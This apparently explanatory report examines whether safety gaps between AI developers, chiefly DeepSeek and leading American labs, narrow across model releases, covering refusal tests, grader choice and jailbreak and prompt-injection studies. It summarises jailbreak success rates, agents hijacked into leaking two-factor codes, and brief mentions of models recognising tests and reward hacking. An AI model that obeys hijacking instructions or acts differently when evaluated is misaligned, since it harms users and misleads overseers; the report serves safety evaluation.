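# Whether Safety Gaps Between AI Developers Narrow Over Successive Model Releases

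## What a safety gap is and how to tell whether it narrows

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for a nerve agent recipe, working malware, or a phishing email aimed at a named person. Some companies do this far better than others. A safety gap is the difference between two developers' failure rates when researchers give their models the same forbidden requests at about the same time. On each measure, the leading developer has the best-scoring model and the lagging developer has the worst, so a company can lead on one measure and lag on another. Developers replace their models every few months, so researchers can track a gap from release to release. Regulators, corporate customers and the companies' critics want to know whether it closes.

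Most of the argument concerns two companies. One is DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that became popular worldwide in early 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means the company publishes their parameters and anyone can download, run and alter them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse. The American models in the comparison answered 8%. A year later the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI found a newer DeepSeek model safer than its predecessors on several tests, though failures remained, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

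The other company is xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which makes the Grok models and has also traded as SpaceXAI since 2026. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI worked out what it would cost an attacker to get each of four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attempts. Google's result was similar to xAI's, which is a reason not to treat "laggard" as a permanent label.

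### How testers measure refusal

A refusal test needs a list of requests that a model ought to turn down. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, used thirty requests about offensive hacking. CAISI gave each one a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose, because a lot of security work looks the same whether an attacker or a defender does it. Other lists have thousands of requests, such as the one Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, which has 5,694 prompts covering government regulations and company policies. But even a long list can include requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about politics from a well-cited jailbreak study. Answering would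 clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in the other two, so a model that answered those two would wrongly be counted as unsafe.

The tester also has to choose the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the temperature (how much randomness goes into the wording of an answer), and how long the model may reason. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at the settings recommended by its developer, Z.ai, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores.

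The answers must then be graded to decide which count as failures. Human experts are slow and expensive, so the grader is usually another language model, and graders apply different standards. CAISI's headline figure counts only answers that its model graders scored as fully compliant. Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader and, on three of their tests, accepted an answer as safe only if it contained nothing that would help. A partly useful answer would therefore count as a failure on those tests but not in CAISI's figure. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, since a model can comply with a jailbreak and still produce nothing useful. The best jailbreak for GLM-5.2 tended to lower the level of detail.

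Without an attack, the result is the compliance rate, the percentage of requests the model should refuse but fulfils. With jailbreaks or other attacks, it is the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. Lower is safer for both. CAISI tried thirty public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective one for that model. With only thirty requests, one answer moves the rate by more than three points, and the standard error is about nine points when the true rate is 50%, so a small improvement between releases may be noise.

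The choice of test can greatly change the size of a gap. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 responded safely to 51.6% of the policy prompts and OpenAI's o3-mini to 70.1%, a gap of 18.5 points. In a simulated phishing campaign, o3-mini refrained from attacking in 95% of conversations and R1 in none.

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on tests of harmful requests but be useless, so careful testers add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, giving the refusal rate more weight. In Zhou and colleagues' check on 250 harmless prompts, o3-mini, the safer model, answered 92.8% in full and R1 answered 96.0%, so o3-mini was slightly more prone to needless refusals.

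In a refusal test, the attacker is the user. In agent hijacking, also called prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who hides instructions in an email, website or code repository that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. CAISI lists theft of the user's private data and the running of malicious code among the possible results. Testers measure the risk by planting an attack in the data of a simulated workplace and counting the scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. For its early experiments, CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, Slack and banking environments, each with tools the agent can use.

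### Safeguards inside the model and around it

A developer's safeguards include refusal training inside the model and filters and monitoring around it, which CAISI calls model-level and system-level safeguards. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is in use, gives examples of system-level safeguards: Anthropic runs classifiers on its own servers that can stop the model from answering, and OpenAI offers its customers a free moderation service for text and images.

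Only someone who controls the servers can enforce that outer layer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the place where the model runs, and a developer that releases open weights has almost none. The developer of a closed model can restrict access or withdraw the model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai can guard its own hosted service, but those protections no longer apply once someone runs the weights on other hardware.

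This is why a test of downloaded weights and a test of the live product can disagree about the same model. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, as a self-hosting user would, but tested the American models through cloud services with the filters the public gets. The measured gap therefore includes differences in filters as well as in training. CAISI cautioned that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also used local weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, whereas Fangcun tested DeepSeek through its public service. Comparing CAISI's 2025 figures with Fangcun's from October 2026 means comparing two test set-ups as well as two models.

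Testing the live product and testing downloaded weights are both legitimate. Most customers use the live product, while an attacker with some hardware can run the downloaded weights. Testing those weights with prompts alone still overstates their safety, because an attacker can modify them to remove the refusals. The distinction also matters for trends, because a closed developer can quickly widen the gap by switching on a new classifier, without changing the model.

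### Three measures, and how they disagree

If *L* is the lagging developer's failure rate and *B* is the best developer's, the difference, *L* − *B*, is the number of extra harmful answers per hundred requests, and the ratio, *L* ÷ *B*, is how many times as often the lagging model fails. CAISI's summary of its 2025 DeepSeek tests gave both rates for jailbreaking, 94% against 8%, which is a difference of 86 points or a ratio of nearly twelve. For hijacking, it reported only that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions, which could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

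Suppose the lagging developer's model fulfils 90% of forbidden requests and the leader's fulfils 10%, and some releases later the figures are 20% and 0.5%. The difference between them has shrunk from 80 percentage points to 19.5, but the ratio has grown from 9 to 40.

| | Lagging developer | Leading developer | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, one attempt | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 9 |
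| Later, one attempt | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 points | 40 |
| Earlier, ten attempts | nearly 100% | 65% | 35 points | 1.5 |
| Later, ten attempts | 89% | 5% | 84 points | 18 |

On one attempt, the gap narrowed by three quarters when measured in points but more than quadrupled when measured as a ratio. The leader cut its failures by a factor of 20, while the laggard cut its failures by a factor of 4.5.

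The lower rows apply a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use: if one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For an attacker who can ask ten times, the difference was 35 points at the start and is 84 points now, so the gap widened on both measures. The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. With real models, some requests nearly always get through and others almost never do, so repetition helps the attacker less than the formula implies.

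The difference is probably the better guide for a company choosing a chatbot for its staff. The ratio matters more for someone worried about persistent attackers, but it becomes very unstable when the leader's rate is near zero. If the leader's rate drops from 0.5% to 0.25%, a change of one answer in 400, and the other developer's rate stays the same, the ratio doubles.

The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions in real data. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested a newer generation of four model families with the prompts from an earlier study. Attack success fell from 62.4% to 41.2% for Mistral's Pixtral, from 38.6% to 33.4% for Alibaba's Qwen and from 19.2% to 14.7% for OpenAI's GPT models. Anthropic's Claude, the most resistant family, did not improve. The gap between Pixtral and GPT narrowed by both measures, from 43.2 points to 26.5 and from a ratio of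 3.3 to 2.8. The difference between Qwen and GPT fell only slightly, from 19.4 points to 18.7, while the ratio rose from 2.0 to 2.3. The rank order of the families stayed the same.

Lag, the third measure, is how long after the leader another developer reaches the same level. Evaluators have mostly measured it for capabilities. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method from school examinations in which models are the students and tasks are the questions. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, fitted so that the model's chance of success on the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The lag is the time since the best American models had the same ability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models more directly and found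 that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February.

In the constructed example, the lagging developer ends at 20%, while the leader was already at 10% when the comparison began. If the two dates are a year apart, the laggard is more than a year behind. Measuring the exact lag would require running the leader's older models through the same test, and if the leader was never as bad as 20%, the lag would be undefined. Safety lags are harder to measure than capability lags because capability mostly rises from release to release, while refusal rates don't move steadily in one direction.

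### How a trend can be false

When a safety gap only appears to narrow, the most common reason is a changed test. The industry consortium MLCommons measures how much more often systems give unsafe answers under attack than without an attack. The average increase was 19.8 points in an earlier version of its benchmark and 7.57 points in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns against reading the drop as a large improvement, because the systems, prompts, attacks and graders had all changed. In the October results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than average, giving fewer unsafe answers under attack than without an attack. Five months earlier, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) had reported that different attacks on the same model succeeded 98 to 100% of the time.

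Changing only the grader can also change a safety score greatly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one family of attacks at 96.0% with a grader that looks for keywords and at 2.7% with a language model as grader. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) checked six automated graders against human labels and found that the choice of grader is an important source of variation. Using the same grader throughout doesn't fully solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each have a true failure rate of 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. Because half of each model's answers are failures, its expected score is the average of the share of failures the grader catches and the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. If the grader catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for one model, that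 model scores 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the other, that model scores 46%. The measured gap is 14 points, although the true failure rates are equal.

A test also stops revealing differences between models once all of them pass almost every time or all of them fail. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, using separate practice scenarios to pick the best attack for each situation, and none succeeded, so on that test the gap had closed. CAISI then had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed ones.

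Jailbreaks can distort comparisons between releases in either direction. If a jailbreak appears in the summer and testers use it on a model released in the autumn without retesting the spring model, the newer model looks worse. A developer can also train against known jailbreaks, which improves its model's scores on those more than its resistance to new ones.

Developers' own figures need particular care, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that most public safety data comes from them. Capability tests show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, but on CAISI's suite, which CAISI had fixed before seeing any results, the gap was eight months. Developers may also publish no safeguard figures at all, as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Government testers have interests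 as well. The US Commerce Secretary presented CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a good reason for other laboratories to repeat the test, though not a reason to doubt the 94% figure. Independent tests can also make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves differently when tested, and Fangcun cautioned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise its tests.

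Finally, a developer's gap to the leader can jump between two dates simply because a different company has taken first place. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker of 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted hijacking best, with a 2.3% failure rate. On reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%, worse than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

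### What would count as real narrowing

Suppose the lagging developer's failure rate stays at 90% while the leader's rises from 10% to 30%. The difference falls from 80 points to 60, and the ratio falls from 9 to 3. The gap narrows by both measures, though neither developer has become safer and the leader's users are worse off. A gap therefore means little without the two failure rates behind it. It narrows through better safety only if the lagging developer's failure rate falls while the leader's holds steady or falls more slowly.

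The best evidence would come from comparing models using the same test, attacks, grader and deployment settings. The comparison would cover at least four models, the old and new releases of both developers, and test them all at about the same time so that each faces the attacks invented since the first release. The tester would allow the same number of attempts for every model and, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, report the grader's errors separately for each. An outside body would run the tests from a list it had fixed in advance and kept at least partly private. For an open-weight model, it would report results for the downloaded version and the hosted service side by side.

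The improvement should also hold up against attacks that adapt to the model, repeated attempts, and long conversations in which a user gradually changes the context. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how models behave in real use. The model should still answer harmless requests about as often as before, since a developer can achieve a low rate of compliance with harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. The improvement should also last beyond one release.

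If the difference and the ratio both fall under those conditions, there is little room to dispute that the gap has narrowed. If only the difference falls, as in the constructed example, the lagging developer's model has become much safer for the people who use it, but the leader has cut its failures by a larger proportion.

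## DeepSeek from R1 to V4

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, soon after V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 was based. An update, R1-0528, came out on 28 May 2025. V3.1 and V3.2 followed later that year, and V4 Pro in April 2026. Outside researchers attacked most of these models, and nearly all the researchers found that jailbreaks easily got harmful answers. It is harder to establish how safety changed between releases, because testers seldom ran the same test on a model and its successor.

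### R1 and the 100% result

On 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after R1 came out, Cisco published the test that most shaped the model's reputation. Its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. HarmBench covers cybercrime and chemical weapons but also harassment, misinformation and copyright violations, as SecurityWeek noted. For each prompt, the team ran a program that searches for a jailbreak, and it found one for all 50. Software detected refusals, people verified the jailbreaks, and the test cost less than $50. Fortune (2025) wrote that the chatbot "apparently has big holes in its security safeguards".

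Cisco also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded on 26% of the 50 prompts for o1 and 36% for Claude, according to Capacity, and on 96% for Llama, according to Futurism. That is 13, 18 and 48 prompts. R1 failed on all 50, and chance can't explain a difference that large from o1 and Claude. But Llama failed on only two fewer, and a model that fails 96% of the time in the long run would still fail on all 50 prompts in about one test out of eight. One reader commented under Cisco's post that Llama and GPT-4o hadn't done much better than R1.

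Cisco suggested that the methods DeepSeek used to train R1 cheaply, including reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on another's output), "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's test couldn't show this because it compared finished models. Zhou and colleagues came closer to checking it by comparing Meta's Llama 3.3 with a smaller reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by retraining Llama 3.3 on data from R1. The retrained model gave fewer safe responses on all four of their tests without jailbreaks. On one of these, which consists of requests to write or run malicious code, the share of safe responses fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. Under jailbreaks, however, the retrained model did somewhat better than Llama, failing 74.6% of the time against 82.1%. Retraining a model to reason can apparently weaken its existing refusals, though it doesn't do so on every test.

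Cisco had a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a product for testing and guarding AI models, and its post recommended that companies buy third-party guardrails. Cisco also partly funded the study by Zhou and colleagues, and Cisco researchers helped write it, so the two studies are less independent of each other than they look.

### Twelve per cent against one

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) tested the two models on 1,260 unsafe requests, spread evenly over 14 categories of harm and written the way people ordinarily write, without engineered jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 graded the responses, and the researchers read every response it marked as unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe responses from DeepSeek-R1 (11.98%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.19%). They didn't check the responses that GPT-3.5 marked as safe, so both rates are probably a little low.

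The tenfold ratio compares a filtered service with an unfiltered model. The researchers reached o3-mini through OpenAI's service, which blocked 565 of the prompts, apparently before the model saw them. Without the blocked prompts, o3-mini failed on 15 of 695, or 2.2%. This correction is rough because the filter probably stopped the most blatant requests, but a wide gap remains.

The other complication is that the model they called R1 wasn't the full R1. Their hardware couldn't run it, so they used a 70-billion-parameter version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the model underneath. Zhou and colleagues tested the same retrained Llama and found that it failed about as often as the full R1 under jailbreaks (74.6% against 73.9%), but less often on requests for help with cyberattacks (77.7% against 92.6%). The 12% figure therefore describes the 70-billion-parameter version,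 and the full R1 could be better or worse depending on the subject.

Arrieta and colleagues also belonged to OpenAI's early-access programme for safety testers, which gave them a beta version of o3-mini. They disclosed this, and nothing in the results suggests that it swayed them. They also reported that earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did better than DeepSeek's model on the same prompts.

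### What changed between V3 and R1

Zhou and colleagues tested V3, the full R1 and o3-mini, making theirs one of the few studies to run identical tests on two successive DeepSeek models and a leading model. The table gives failure rates (the share of unsafe responses or successful attacks) and the gap to o3-mini in percentage points.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o3-mini | Gap with V3 | Gap with R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
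| Policy and regulation prompts | 61.2% | 48.4% | 29.9% | 31.3 | 18.5 |
| Jailbreaks | 84.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% | 28.0 | 17.3 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 85.4% | 92.6% | 19.1% | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Malicious code | 17.8% | 50.4% | 4.6% | 13.2 | 45.8 |
| Prompt injection | 34.3% | 40.2% | 15.5% | 18.7 | 24.7 |
| Simulated phishing | 100% | 100% | 5% | 95 | 95 |

DeepSeek moved closer to o3-mini on broad policy questions and jailbreaks but fell further behind on security. The largest change was on malicious code, where V3 had been within 14 points of o3-mini and R1 was nearly 46 points behind. Whether the safety gap seemed to be closing therefore depended on the measure. o3-mini, the leader in early 2025, failed on more than half of the jailbreaks, so it was not a high standard on that measure.

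Zhou and colleagues also found that R1 usually refused when it raised a safety concern in its written reasoning and judged the request unsafe. It answered when it raised no concern or concluded that the request was acceptable. R1 shows this reasoning to the user, and some of it was harmful even when the final answer was a refusal. On the malicious-code test, graders rated 49.6% of the final answers safe but only 38.9% of the reasoning. When R1 did help, it was also more competent than V3. As a simulated phisher, it scored 2.89 out of 5 for social-engineering skill, compared with 2.17 for V3.

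Other groups also found mixed results. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (March 2025) judged R1 riskier than V3. DeepSeek's models held up well against direct harmful requests in that study but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and their safety differed considerably between Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model for combined text and images had seemed very safe, but the researchers attributed its score to the model's limitations rather than its safety training, and warned against taking one good result at face value.

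*Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Wu, Li and Ni, 2025) compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 510 harmful behaviours and seven kinds of attack. DeepSeek's models resisted some automated attacks fairly well but did much worse against prompts written by people, while GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's "mixture of experts" architecture, in which a router activates only a few parts of the network for each input. They think the router often sends jailbreak prompts to parts that safety training has barely affected. This is a hypothesis, since the GPT models also differ from DeepSeek's in training. However, Cisco's 100% result came from an automated attack, which Cisco described as more capable than its own earlier method. Wu and colleagues had tested a version of that earlier method, so a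 model's apparent resistance can depend on how recent the attack is.

### R1-0528 and political refusals

DeepSeek can quickly change what its models decline to discuss. SpeechMap, a non-profit project that tracks how AI models respond to sensitive questions, asked several Chinese models 50 questions on politically sensitive Chinese subjects in Chinese, English and, as a control, Finnish. An AI model then sorted the responses into complete answers, evasions and refusals. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reported the results for the Chinese-language questions. V3 had given complete answers to 52% of them in December 2024, and the original R1 to 30%. R1-0528 gave a complete answer to only one (2%).

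Most of the remaining responses were evasions, often in the phrasing of official statements. Four months earlier, R1 would have given a detailed answer with an official slant to a question about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. R1-0528's answer began with the claim that China's position was well founded in history and law. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than R1, though both versions described Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India administers, as part of China.

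Chinese regulation is the most likely reason for the split between languages. China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A national standard, the "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services", sets out a hierarchy of risks. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) built a Chinese-language benchmark on that hierarchy and used it to test R1 and V3. DeepSeek also became a national champion. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025 and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping in February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for public services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, named DeepSeek in a 2025 planning report as an example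 of AI bringing new risks.

China Media Project infers from this sequence that official attention led to tighter control, and notes that an updated V3 had already become more evasive in March. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial because nobody has published an instruction from the regulator to the company. China Media Project also suggests that Manus, a Chinese agent whose international version freely discussed Tiananmen and criticism of Xi, was still too small to attract the same pressure.

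Political training can cause a model to give irrelevant political answers. Zhou and colleagues asked the original R1 why purple carrots should be denied US visas, a nonsense question that any model could safely answer. R1 replied with a statement about the People's Republic of China and its support for the principle of equality.

Limited evidence suggests that R1-0528 was at most slightly better than R1 at refusing to help criminals. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and the later V3.1 together in September 2025 and described R1-0528 as the most secure of the three. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The original R1 must therefore have answered at least 94%, so the improvement was at most six points. In the four months between the two R1 releases, complete answers to the Chinese political questions fell by 28 points.

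The two measurements are not directly comparable, because SpeechMap asked its questions directly, while CAISI's figure describes requests made with a jailbreak. R1-0528 may well have refused more plain harmful requests than R1 did. Still, a regulator that tests a service with direct questions in Chinese gives the developer a strong reason to train for those questions and much less reason to train against jailbreaks in English.

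### CAISI's comparison with American models

CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes it as the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against leading American models. The evaluation compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. Most measured ability and cost, and a smaller group measured security, safeguards and political bias.

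CAISI's summary reported that DeepSeek's models complied in 94% of jailbreak tests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic, drawing on the full report, gave ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones. The 94% figure falls just below TechRepublic's range, but the gap is more than 80 points in both accounts. The outputs included detailed material for phishing and malware.

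In the simulated hijacking tests, agents that followed the planted instructions sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials. CAISI's summary gave only the twelvefold average for R1-0528, but TechRepublic reported the rates for one scenario, in which the attacker wanted two-factor authentication codes. R1 tried to send the codes out in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%, a ratio of about nine. This is a milder problem than the jailbreak result, since the agent usually stayed on its task, but a company that lets an agent read thousands of emails would still find it unacceptable.

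V3.1 was the newest of the three DeepSeek models and did best on CAISI's capability benchmarks, but the older R1-0528 was the most secure. On CAISI's tests, V3.1 was therefore no safer than the model before it, and probably a little less safe.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did. TechRepublic reported that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models. In a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, CAISI used a larger set of questions and found that R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese. CAISI cautioned that these newer scores are not directly comparable with those in the 2025 report, so the difference between 12% and 26% doesn't show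 that V3.1 was less censored than R1-0528.

Because CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local weights, some of the security gap may come from missing filters rather than weaker training. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has published weights, could help separate the two. If it resisted jailbreaks about as well as the closed American models, training explains most of the gap. CAISI's summary combines the American models into a single 8% figure, so it doesn't show whether gpt-oss did. TechRepublic's upper figure of 12% for American models suggests that none of them came near DeepSeek's rate.

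CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Other companies can add safeguards to DeepSeek's weights, and TechRepublic reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Huawei says this version blocks nearly all common threats, but that claim needs independent confirmation.

### An American assessor and a Chinese rival

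CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI". CAISI's report immediately became part of the political debate in Washington. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

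Parts of the evaluation warrant caution. CAISI chose what to measure, and it listed political bias alongside security among DeepSeek's shortcomings. It reported how often models repeat Chinese government narratives, but its summary has no matching test for American ones, so readers can't tell from it whether DeepSeek's models are unusually propagandist. Some of the benchmarks are also private, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work.

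The jailbreak finding is much harder to dismiss, because researchers with other loyalties keep reaching it too. Wu and colleagues work at a Canadian university, and Arrieta and colleagues at Spanish ones. Fangcun AI, which still found failures in a newer DeepSeek model, is based in Beijing. The weights are also public, so DeepSeek or anyone else could publish a rebuttal with some computing time.

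CAISI's later reports also include findings favourable to Chinese models, which one wouldn't expect from an agency determined to make them look bad. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In its May 2026 report, however, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare. Two months later, CAISI gave a fairly favourable account of how Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. The objection is a reasonable criticism of the 2025 report's framing and choice of topics, but it gives little reason to doubt the 94% figure.

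### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek published its own safety tests of R1 in an appendix to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper. They cover six public benchmarks, a set of in-house tests, safety in many languages and robustness against jailbreaks. The appendix also describes the "risk control" system that surrounds the model in DeepSeek's own service and reports results with and without it, a comparison that the outside studies of R1 lacked.

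The appendix is the closest DeepSeek comes to an answer. Neither TechRepublic's account of the CAISI findings nor FAR.AI's account of its attack on V4 Pro includes a response from the company. The rest of the R1 paper suggests the company's priorities. It describes in detail how DeepSeek kept test questions out of its training data and how it measured performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1.

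### V3.2 and V4

Independent safety figures for V3.2 are scarce. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports some in a study of robots and other physical agents that take their plans from a language model. With V3.2 as the planner and no added protection, 41.9% of malicious instructions ended in the harmful physical outcome, averaged over five kinds of jailbreak, compared with 47.7% for GPT-4o. V3.2 did slightly better, but GPT-4o was released in May 2024, well over a year before V3.2. The result suggests that DeepSeek was at about the level OpenAI had reached more than a year earlier, though only on one unusual test. The study also tested separate guardrail programs that check the planner's work, and the best of them cut V3.2's harmful outcomes to 15.1%, so operators can evidently make up for some of the model's weaknesses.

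V4 Pro was a more serious test because it was a much more capable model. In a report of 1 May 2026, CAISI described it as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The report covered only capability and cost, with no tests of jailbreaking, hijacking or refusals, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek had fixed the problems CAISI criticised seven months earlier.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* appeared ten days later and addressed this. The researchers used DeepSeek's official API, so they were testing the model the company hosts rather than a bare copy on their own machines. They asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro refused every plain request, but three jailbreaks that needed no particular expertise succeeded 98 to 100% of the time, depending on the subject.

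FAR.AI estimated that the three attacks took an attacker roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was also the most successful, at 100%. Someone else had written it for V3.2 and posted it on social media, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged. FAR.AI concluded that DeepSeek's safeguard updates, "if any", had failed to address a weakness that was already public.

The success of a jailbreak circulating on social media against V4 Pro is more damaging to DeepSeek than the percentages. Every developer has difficulty resisting new attacks, and CAISI concluded from its early work on agent hijacking that evaluations must keep adapting because systems that resist known attacks can still fall to new ones. But a developer can collect known jailbreaks from social media and train its next model to refuse them, and DeepSeek had the chance to do that between V3.2 and V4 Pro. Because DeepSeek publishes its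 weights, it also can't repair the copies of V4 Pro that other people have already downloaded.

FAR.AI also found that V4 Pro kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, and that its answers were detailed. Jailbreaks sometimes degrade a model's answers, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2. That gives some protection, which V4 Pro lacked. A 98% failure rate is a bigger problem in a 2026 model than in R1, because the newer model has more knowledge and can do more with it.

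FAR.AI's post doesn't give the number of prompts. It also reports no results for other developers' models under the same attacks, so it shows how badly V4 Pro failed but not how far it was from the leaders. The closest substitute is FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, but that is based on a different procedure, and its four models did not include V4 Pro.

CAISI eventually tested V4's safeguards as a comparison model in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. It plotted V4's results in charts without discussing them separately, but the ordering is clear enough. GLM-5.2 complied with sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, including V4, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI also described GLM-5.2 as "potentially" more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models. By mid-2026, DeepSeek was behind another Chinese developer as well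 as the American leaders.

### Which of these changes are like for like

Cisco gave the original R1 a jailbreak score of 100%, while Zhou and colleagues gave it 73.9% in the same year. CAISI's score from that year must be at least 94%. Comparing Zhou's score with FAR.AI's 98% for V4 Pro would suggest that DeepSeek's safeguards had got much worse, while starting from Cisco's would suggest almost no change. Because the tests differ, neither comparison shows whether the safeguards changed.

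Only a few comparisons use the same test across models. Zhou and colleagues compared V3 and R1 with the same o3-mini and got mixed results. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 together and found R1-0528 slightly ahead, but at a level where the lead means very little. SpeechMap used the same 50 questions from V3 to R1-0528, so the collapse in political answers is the best-documented change in DeepSeek's behaviour, although it isn't an improvement in safety as this report uses the word. FAR.AI's reused jailbreak allows a narrower comparison between V3.2 and V4 Pro. FAR.AI measured its success only on V4 Pro, but the jailbreak was written to beat V3.2, so its continued success is direct evidence that DeepSeek left at least one vulnerability unfixed.

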